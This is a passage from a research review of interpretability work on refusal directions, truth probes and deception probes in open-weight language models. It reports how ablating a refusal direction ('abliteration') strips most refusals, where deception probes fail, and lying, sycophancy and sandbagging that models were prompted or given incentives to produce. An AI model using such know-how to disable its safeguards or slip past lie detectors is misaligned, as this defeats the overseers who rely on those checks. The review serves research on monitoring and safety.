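where c is common to both, s₁ and s₂ are specific to each, and all three are at right angles. The cosine similarity of d₁ and d₂ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they look quite different. But adding either at strength 10 raises the activation by 6 along c. If c determines whether the model refuses and the specific parts shape what it says, steering with d₁ or d₂ gives the same refusal rate in a different style.

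This arithmetic also explains why ablation may transfer less well than steering. Suppose the model refuses when the component along c is above 2.5. A request of the second kind produces the activation 5c + 3s₂. Ablating d₂ reduces the component along c to 1.76, so the model complies. Ablating d₁ reduces it only to 3.2, so the model still refuses. A researcher can compensate for a small shared component by steering more strongly, but ablation has no adjustable strength.

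Joad and colleagues found evidence of a shared component using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, drawn from a large learned set called "features". For each of 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 features in each of three layers of Gemma by how much more often each feature was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. In each layer, about 880 features ranked in the top 1,000 for every category. Many of these may have little influence on refusal, but steering with an average of just the top 10 features for a category also raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, and random features had much weaker effects.

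The ablation results were far less uniform. On a test set that mixed all 11 kinds of refusal, ablating the crime direction removed 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating any of the other ten single-category directions removed 4% or less. In Qwen 7B, the share removed ranged from about 1% to well over half.

The choice of example prompts mattered a great deal. A direction from a small, filtered set of harmful and harmless prompts removed 76% of refusals in Gemma, while another direction from the same source dataset removed only 2%. The filtered set's direction removed 96% of refusals in the safety group but only 25% of refusals of requests the model couldn't carry out or understand. This direction came close to controlling Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, as the original paper claimed, but did not control the wider range of refusals.

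Joad and colleagues conclude that a direction drawn from all 11 categories suppresses refusal broadly, but their detailed results support this less strongly. The direction computed from an even sample of every category removed an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma and 35% in Qwen 7B. The higher figures in their summary match those for directions computed from more selective sets of prompts.

### The single-direction claim on newer models

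A narrower version of the 2024 claim still holds. In many open-weight chat models, intervening on one well-chosen direction is enough to remove most refusals of harmful requests or to cause refusals of harmless ones. This doesn't show that refusal has only one direction, or that every model has one that works this well.

The basic effect still appears in recent studies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reproduces it in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as a routine check. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates, and adding it raised them. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, removing it barely changed the probability of the correct letter, so the edit affected whether the model would answer more than it affected what the model knew. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares newer Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and finds that abliteration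 has not become uniformly harder.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a clear exception in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. A direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals on new requests, and one taken from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Narrow example prompts probably don't explain the end-of-prompt direction's failure, because the examples used to compute it spanned many categories. A third direction, averaged over the chain of thought, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent, which a test that only counted refusals would have missed.

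## What do the example pairs behind each direction contrast?

The prompts behind a refusal direction can decide whether ablating it removes most refusals or hardly any, and truth and honesty directions depend on their examples at least as much. A direction found by comparing two sets of examples may represent anything that differs consistently between them. An unintended difference of this kind is called a confound. The table gives a sample pair for each of the four main comparisons:

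| Comparison | One side | Other side | Tokens read | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | A request for a defamatory article about a US president | A request for three health benefits of yoga | Between the request and the answer | Topic, source of the prompts, the coming answer |
| True and false statements | "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia." | "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa." | End of the statement | How predictable the words are |
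| One statement, two instructions | Told to pretend to be honest: "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France." | Told to pretend to be dishonest: the same sentence | Most of the statement | Instruction, persona, whether the statement obeys the instruction |
| The model's own answers | As the default assistant: the Moon landing was real | As a conspiracy theorist: the government faked it | Usually the answer | Persona, wording, how predictable the words are |

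### Requests a model refuses or answers

Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from four existing collections and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the two sets differ in topic and probably in style. The two requests in the table come from their tests, not from the examples behind the direction. They recorded activations at the chat template's tokens, the fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. The model has processed the whole request by then but generated nothing, so the wording of the answer can't affect the comparison.

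The two sets also differ in whether the model is about to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones. Relabeling the requests as "refused" and "answered" would change only 4 of the 200 labels and barely change the difference between the averages. So the data capture the behavior researchers want to control, along with any other differences between the sets. Choosing the direction by its effect on refusals should have eliminated any candidate that represented only topic or style.

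### True and false statements

The Krasnodar pair comes from a dataset by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, which von Klinski and colleagues used to train two probes. One probe reads plain statements at their final token. The other reads the token that ends the assistant's turn in a chat where the user asks the model to state a fact and the researchers write the statement as the assistant's reply.

Neither version contains an act of lying, because the researchers chose the false statements and the model never had to decide whether to report its belief or hide it.

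True statements also tend to be more predictable. After "The city of Krasnodar is in", a model probably assigns a higher probability to "Russia" than to "South Africa", so a probe could succeed by measuring how probable the words are or how closely the two names are associated. Adding negated statements helps separate truth from association, because "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia" is false even though it links the same two names. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, earlier work found that some truth probes misclassified negated versions of their own training statements.

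### One statement under two instructions

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced pairs that combine the same true statement with opposite instructions. They told the model to pretend to be "an honest person" or "a dishonest person" making statements about the world, supplied the statement as the model's response, and applied PCA to the differences between activations at matching tokens. Later researchers have reused these pairs to train deception probes. For example, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used 306 of them, including the Eiffel Tower pair.

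The supplied statement is always true, so even the "dishonest" side of each pair contains no lies. Researchers partly address this by ignoring the last five tokens of the response. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* gives the example of stopping at "The blue whale is the...", which could still end in "largest" or "smallest". If a model told to deceive is preparing a false ending at that point, its activations may reflect an intention to lie.

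The pairs may also differ in obedience. A true statement complies with the instruction to be honest but not with the instruction to be dishonest, and it is presumably less predictable after the latter. The pairs alone cannot separate honesty from obedience, predictability or the persona the model has been told to adopt.

The direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on new examples with over 90% accuracy, but a direction that represented only the instruction would have done as well. So Zou and colleagues also tried it on two scenarios with no such instruction. In one, the model wrote that it would admit to a teacher that it had copied a friend's homework. In the other, it had killed someone and wrote that it would tell the police it had acted in self-defense. Activations along the direction suggested more dishonesty in the second scenario. This is encouraging, but it comes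 from only two scenarios, which differ in much more than honesty.

A lie detector built from the direction also responded to talk about lying. It flagged the words "say that I did better" in an honest answer, where the model said it might be tempting to lie about its grade but would report the real one.

### A model's own answers

In some pairs, the model writes both the true and the false answers itself. The Moon landing pair comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who had three models answer questions first as the default assistant and then as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly.

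In this dataset, the system prompt alone is enough to tell which answers are true. The true answers were also more predictable than the false ones in 83% of pairs on average. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version, in which both answers follow the persona prompt. This removes the difference in prompts but makes the true answer less predictable than the false one.

Other researchers tell the model to lie. *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, a series of blog posts, keeps only statements that the model can judge correctly and then asks it to respond "in a lying manner". In a post on the *iterative refinement stages of lying in llms*, Llama-2-70b-chat agreed that the turtle is the fastest mammal and added that turtles have a "special turbo boost". The model could very likely have judged this claim correctly, but its answer would fool hardly anyone, and it differs from an honest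 answer in tone as well as truth.

Giving a model a reason to lie and sorting its answers by whether it lies is the closest parallel to sorting requests by whether the model refuses them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) uses this method with Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a scenario, the relevant fact and an incentive to deceive, but no instruction to deceive. Another model judged whether each answer was honest. In a check on 120 responses, the judge agreed with a human on 85% of ratings for fabrication and 82% for omission, so some labels are probably wrong. If some scenarios tempt the model more than others, the honest and deceptive answers will also differ by topic.

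### Testing for confounds

Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which the true answer lacks a property that usually goes with truth:

- **Likelihood:** After a series of rounds that reward wrong answers, the prompt asks whether 11 is prime. The model now expects the answer "no".
- **Persona belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it is free to answer 13 or 42.
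- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and demands an answer in square brackets. The test compares "(13)", which is correct, with "[11]", which has the right format.

They ran these tests and both versions of the persona dataset on probes from earlier work and on one of their own. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones:

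| Training data | Personas, separate prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
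| Instructed answers, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes in the table failed the compliance test badly, usually ranking the obedient false answer above the disobedient true one. We would expect this from the probes trained on instruction pairs if their directions partly represent obedience. But the probe trained on plain statements also failed, even though its training data contained no instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the link between honesty and obedience comes from the model's training, because a model trained to be honest breaks a rule whenever it says something false.

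The scores depend on more than the examples. The two probes trained on instruction pairs used nearly identical data but scored 0.824 and 0.438 when both persona answers followed the same prompt. They differed in how the researchers fitted them and which layer they read.

For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with instructions to answer incorrectly. For example, they told the model always to answer "no", asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, and labeled "yes" as honest. This separates truth from obedience and predictability, so the probe's perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the persona dataset is better evidence that the change helped. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 when both persona answers followed the same prompt.

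Even with these confounds removed, the labels indicate only whether an answer is factually correct. The new probe works in more settings, but it is better described as a truth probe than as a probe for the decision to lie.

### Changing the instruction pair

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* measured how much the wording of the instructions affects probe performance. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens read. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%.

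The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, not the content of a statement. The results are consistent with that, but the design of the pairs would favor the same results even if the probes detected something else. The same facts appear on both sides, so changing them should have little effect on what a probe learns. Changing the instructions, however, alters the difference it learns to detect, whether that difference is an intention, a persona or the wording of a command.

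The researchers then compared probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses, including five based on MASK and one on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 new instruction pairs for this comparison. Of these, 34 rephrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, 16 targeted particular kinds of deception, and 7 were controls for behaviors such as joking. For example, the pair for overt lies contrasted stating the truth with stating the opposite, and the pair for concealment contrasted being open about the basis for a claim with leaving out relevant context.

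The probe with the default instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The gains varied widely between datasets. On a game in which the model tried to convince a user of something, the default probe scored 0.984 and the best targeted probe 0.985. On MASK questions about well-known facts, the default probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

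The 0.797 probably overstates what anyone could achieve in practice, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data they scored it on. To check how much this mattered, they repeatedly split each dataset in half. The best probe on one half was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So the differences between probes are partly real, but the rankings were unstable on some datasets. On one dataset, in which a model is asked to double down on a lie, the rankings from the two halves were only weakly correlated (0.20), so part of the apparent improvement there from 0.565 to 0.727 may be luck.

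The researchers also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8. This is better evidence that a targeted probe can work when someone knows in advance which kind of deception to look for. But the prompts used to generate the datasets asked the model for the behavior, so the results don't show how well targeted probes would detect unprompted lies.

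Probes trained on part of an evaluation dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses, but the instruction pairs did not isolate it. But some of that information may be specific to the dataset, so these scores don't show that a better honesty direction exists.

Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave closely related scores, with an average correlation of 0.85, so the 16 kinds of deception do not each have a separate direction. The researchers found five clusters, one of which contained only the controls. They tested one fairly small model, in English, and included no tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

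### Lying or playing a liar

The standard instruction pairs begin with the word "pretend", so the direction may represent acting a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises this problem for fictional scenarios in general. A model playing a deceptive character may not intend to give anyone a false belief, in which case a detector has no deceptive intent to find.

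*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on instructed pairs detected that the model was under deceptive instructions, even when its output happened to be correct, and could not separate successful from failed deception. The paper also found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes, while adding examples in four other styles improved their performance on styles absent from the training data.

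However, directions from instructed lying sometimes transfer to unprompted lying, which suggests that they represent more than role-play. A direction that represented only role-play should be of little use when nobody has asked the model to play a role. Glover reports in *Caught and Corrected* that steering a model by adding an honesty direction can override an explicit instruction to hide a problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, scores from the control probes, including one for role-play, also clustered apart from those of the deception probes.

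Luikham compared the directions for instructed and unprompted deception. At the response tokens, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. But even a similarity of 0.52 means that only about 27% (0.52²) of the instructed direction's squared length lies along the unprompted one. It is also unclear whether the shared part represents dishonesty. Both datasets put the relevant fact in the prompt, so the overlap could partly represent a mismatch between the prompt and the answer.

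The overlap almost disappears at the last token of the prompt, where the similarities were 0.05 and 0.01. By then, a model instructed to lie has already processed the instructions, whereas a model given only an incentive to lie may not have settled on an answer. A probe trained on unprompted deception at that token reached an AUROC of only 0.604, compared with 0.981 at the response tokens. Yet directions from the last prompt token worked better for controlling lying through steering than directions from the response.

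## Is truth one direction or several?

Pairs of true and false statements are easy to write on any topic and in any grammatical form, so researchers can check whether a truth direction found on one kind of statement also works on another. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) ran this check on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements that the models very likely understood.

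### One direction across topics

Most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets follow a fixed template. One contains statements about which country a city is in, one translates Spanish words into English, and two compare numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y"). Others add "not" to these sentences or join two of them with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark also collected nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, to check whether a probe was only measuring how predictable the text is.

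Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect a model's verdict. They gave the model a false statement placing Chicago in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". Then, one token and layer at a time, they swapped in activations from a second run that had Toronto in place of Chicago. The verdict moved toward "TRUE" when they swapped activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement (mostly at its period), or at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They looked for truth directions at the end of the statement because the model has read the whole statement by then but has not yet reached the request for a verdict.

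"The Geometry of Truth" uses a mass-mean probe, which is another name for difference-in-means. The paper favors it over logistic regression, which can find a direction that classifies statements well but isn't the truth direction. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0), and the statements also vary along (1, 1) for an unrelated reason. Logistic regression will lean toward (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the truth direction, because scores along (1, −1) ignore the unrelated variation. The difference between the averages for true and false statements recovers (1, 0), because the unrelated variation cancels out.

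Probes trained only on the two kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models. Predictability can't explain all of the results, because the true statements among the negated city sentences tend to be the improbable ones. For example, a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind.

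Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect the model's verdicts. They showed the model two Spanish translations labeled true or false, followed by a third to judge, and added the truth direction to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the share of the gap that the intervention closed:

effect = (verdict after the shift − verdict on false statements) / (verdict on true statements − verdict on false statements)

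Each verdict is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and the formula for true statements swaps the two groups. If the verdict averages 0.8 on true statements and −0.8 on false ones, an intervention that raises the second figure to 0.56 has an effect of 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. The table gives some of the results:

| Examples behind the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
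|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction found on sentences about cities can therefore reverse most of a model's verdict on Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that some of the control transfers between topics. Accurate classification did not guarantee this control, since the two methods classified the Spanish sentences about equally well, but the logistic regression directions had much weaker effects in the 13B model.

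The last row does not fit this reading well. A direction found without any factual statements closed 70% of the gap in one case, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. True Spanish translations are also much more probable than false ones (a correlation of 0.95), so part of the effect may come from probability. Negated sentences would have been a better test because the true ones tend to be less probable than the false ones.

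### Why "not" reverses a truth probe

Probes trained without negated statements performed poorly on them. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a probe may partly measure how closely two names are associated. A close association is a sign of truth in a statement without "not", but a sign of falsehood in a negated one.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modeled the problem with two directions. They approximated each activation as

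a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always runs from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P runs from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, let μ = (0, 0), t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 3). The formula gives these four activations:

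| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score along (2, 3) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | true | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| "Paris is in Japan." | false | (−2, −3) | −13 | −4 |
| "Paris is not in Japan." | true | (2, −3) | −5 | 4 |
| "Paris is not in France." | false | (−2, 3) | 5 | −4 |

Difference-in-means on the two affirmative statements gives a direction parallel to (2, 3). This direction separates them by a wide margin but ranks the false negated statement above the true one. Across all four statements, the true ones average (2, 0) and the false ones average (−2, 0). Adding the negated pair therefore cancels the second coordinate, which had helped separate the affirmative pair, and the resulting direction classifies all four statements correctly.

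In Llama-3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones. Two directions seemed to be enough. After Bürger and colleagues averaged out variation unrelated to truth, two principal components explained more than 60% of what remained, and adding German sentences or sentences with "and" or "or" produced no important third component. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral models.

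A probe based on the general direction reached 94% accuracy on new topics, about the same as ordinary logistic regression. It outperformed logistic regression, 94% to 79%, at classifying replies in role-play scenarios, such as one where an estate agent knows a house has termites but tells the buyer it has none. But the role-play test used only the 104 of 208 replies that one of the researchers judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful.

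Bürger and colleagues also found signs of narrower directions. When they removed both truth directions from the training activations, a probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics. They did not intervene on any of these directions, so their results don't show whether the directions control the model's answers.

### The second direction fades with depth

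Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the share of truth-related variation each direction explains changes across layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated.

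The made-up example helps explain what this does to a probe. If the two directions are at right angles, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives a true negated statement the score

|t_G|² − |t_P|²

which is 4 − 9 = −5 in the example. The probe should therefore rank negated statements backwards while t_P is longer, do no better than chance when the two are equal, and work once t_G is longer. This matches the real results quite well. Probes trained on affirmative city sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but generalized well in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama-2-13B, where the axes separating true from false in the two datasets were at first opposite, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

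For simple facts, one truth direction seems to be enough to handle negation if researchers choose the layer well. Poulis and colleagues describe the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the model's processing.

### General and domain-specific directions

A model has some reason to learn a general truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In such text, recognizing that one statement is false helps predict what comes next. The model first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. This shows one way a general direction could form, though true and false statements are grouped far less consistently in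 real training text.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But they scored close to chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user.

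A single probe trained on all the domains together performed well on every one, including sycophantic lies, which is the best evidence for a general direction. In a related experiment, the accuracy of the first direction from joint training ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on lies about insider trading. A shared direction may therefore exist even when transfer from one domain to another is poor, because training on one domain may miss it.

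The best evidence for domain-specific directions comes from removing the shared ones. Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on all the domains and projected its direction out of the activations, then did the same for groups of related domains. Afterwards, the activations still contained directions that were accurate in one domain but close to chance in the others.

I think the general direction is less well established than the joint probe's results suggest. The probe's test examples were new, but they came from domains it had trained on, so they don't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind of lie. The probe also can't rely on literal truth alone. In one dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues count true statements as the lies because the user expects false ones. A direction that tracked only literal truth would rank these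 examples backwards. The joint probe might combine truth with the instruction, much as the polarity-sensitive direction combines truth with the word "not".

Researchers on the other side of the debate have pointed to geometry. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work by Azizian and coauthors, who found that truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. They reply that ordinary cosine similarity is misleading here, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. They instead weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

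similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Two probes with directions a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the similarity weighted by these variances is 91/109, or about 0.83, so the probes will rank most examples in much the same order.

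The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This is not very surprising, because the weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer separate notions of truth from a low cosine similarity. The same caution applies to the low similarities between directions for different kinds of refusal.

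The general direction had the widest coverage as a probe, but steering with it did not make the model more accurate. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. The test may also have favored the domain-specific directions, because most of them came from factual data, while the general direction came partly from sycophantic lies. The sycophancy direction did even worse than the general one.

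Probes can also fail on statements harder than those they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on similar statements listing five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A probe trained on sums with one operation transferred well to simple facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but one trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

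These failures are weaker evidence for separate truth directions than the failure on sycophantic lies. Poulis and colleagues labeled the statements by whether they were correct and did not check whether the models could judge them. If a model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while reading the statement, it may have no belief about the answer for a probe to find. This explanation fits the five-city lists less well, because the second probe shows that the activations contained information the first one missed.

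### What context changes

People rarely give a model an isolated sentence to judge. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) studied how truth directions change when a statement comes with relevant text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. The researchers told four models to answer each statement twice, once supporting it and once refuting it. They then subtracted the activation just before the false answer from the activation just before the true answer. They did this for each statement with and without context, and compared the two resulting vectors.

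The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became much more similar in the middle layers, but never identical. In later layers, the angle between them either stayed about the same or grew again. Text that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vectors more than text that agreed with it. In the final layers of Llama and Mistral, the contradictory text turned them 12 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did.

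Adarsh and colleagues also compared the vectors' squared lengths, and separately tested how often steering switched a model's answer. The table gives the range across eight datasets. A length ratio above 1 means that context made the vector longer:

| Model | Squared length with context / without, final layer | Answers switched, no context | Answers switched, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.01 to 1.34 | 71 to 100% | 100% |
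| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.85 to 1.18 | 98 to 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.98 to 1.13 | 45 to 100% | 11 to 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.95 to 1.26 | 100% | 100% |

The ratios use squared lengths, so even the largest, 1.34, means the vector grew by only about 16%. Steering worked almost every time except in Qwen, where it switched only 11% of answers when the context contradicted the model's knowledge. These figures are for the best layer and strength in each case, and each direction came from the same dataset as the test statements. They show that a truth direction can control answers in a given context, but don't test whether one direction works in all contexts.

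The angles are also weaker evidence about truth than they appear. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a statement reverses both of its vectors, which leaves the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. These quantities measure how context changes the difference between being told to support a statement and being told to refute it, a difference that may have little to do with truth.

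Poulis and colleagues provide a more direct test, because the truth labels do affect their probes. They put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with the question were almost perpendicular to those found without it, and probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when it was added. Yet the question improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, and differently worded questions produced closely aligned directions. One possible explanation is that the model represents the "yes" or "no" it is about to give, which would look similar for any topic.

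### How this compares with refusal

Refusal also has several directions, including whole cones of them, so finding more than one truth direction does not by itself mean that truth is harder to control than refusal. Truth and refusal differ in how interchangeable their directions are. Joad and colleagues steered along directions for 11 kinds of refusal and got much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests with each one. The closest parallel for truth is the direction from city sentences that changed verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, but both datasets consist of short, simple facts.

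A single direction can handle negation in the middle layers, and it transfers well between topics when the statements are simple. Changes in context are a bigger problem. None of these studies tested whether one fixed direction controls a model's verdicts across negation, context and topic together. Such a test could find a direction on plain factual sentences and apply it, at the same layer and strength, to negated statements on a new topic, with a document in the prompt that contradicts them.

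## Is what a model believes stored apart from what it reports?

A truth probe might detect either what a model believes about a statement or the answer the model is about to give. The two agree when the model is honest, so data from honest runs can't show which one the probe detects. Researchers have gone further in separating a similar pair in refusal, the judgment that a request is harmful and the decision to decline it.

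### Judging harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues conceded that their refusal direction might represent harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harm and refusal at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the template tokens that follow it. The model has already read the whole request at both positions.

The template tokens contribute to refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests that three models refused with and without them:

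| Model | With the template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Most refusals remained, so the models don't depend entirely on these tokens, and some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt format. But the result suggested that a model might judge harm by the time the instruction ends and form its refusal afterwards.

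To check this, Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Llama-3, for example, refused a question about how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. For each request, they measured whether the activation was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones. At the last instruction token, activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, so the refused trading question would be grouped with the harmless requests. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama-2 this pattern appeared only in later layers.

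Difference-in-means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. In Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, but low similarity alone doesn't show that they do different things.

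The best evidence comes from a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. The prompt describes a user's request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judges a request harmful would normally tend to refuse, but here that judgment favors "Certainly". For a harmless request, a direction that represents harm should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a direction that only promotes refusal should keep it at "No".

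Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction moved answers about harmless requests toward "Certainly", and subtracting it moved answers about harmful requests toward "No". Adding the refusal direction mostly left "No" in place. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", the opposite of what we would expect if that direction represented harm.

However, the comparison is flawed because the researchers applied the two directions to different tokens. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to every token of the prompt, including the template. Some of the difference in results could come from this choice. Also, "No" is an answer in this task and not a refusal, so the refusal direction may partly represent negative wording. Zhao and colleagues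 describe their work as an existence proof, and all three models they tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The harmfulness direction also varies more by topic than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other topics, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness direction. When the researchers subtracted the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence from requests on that topic, the model answered "No" every time, but it did so only 32% of the time when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning instead.

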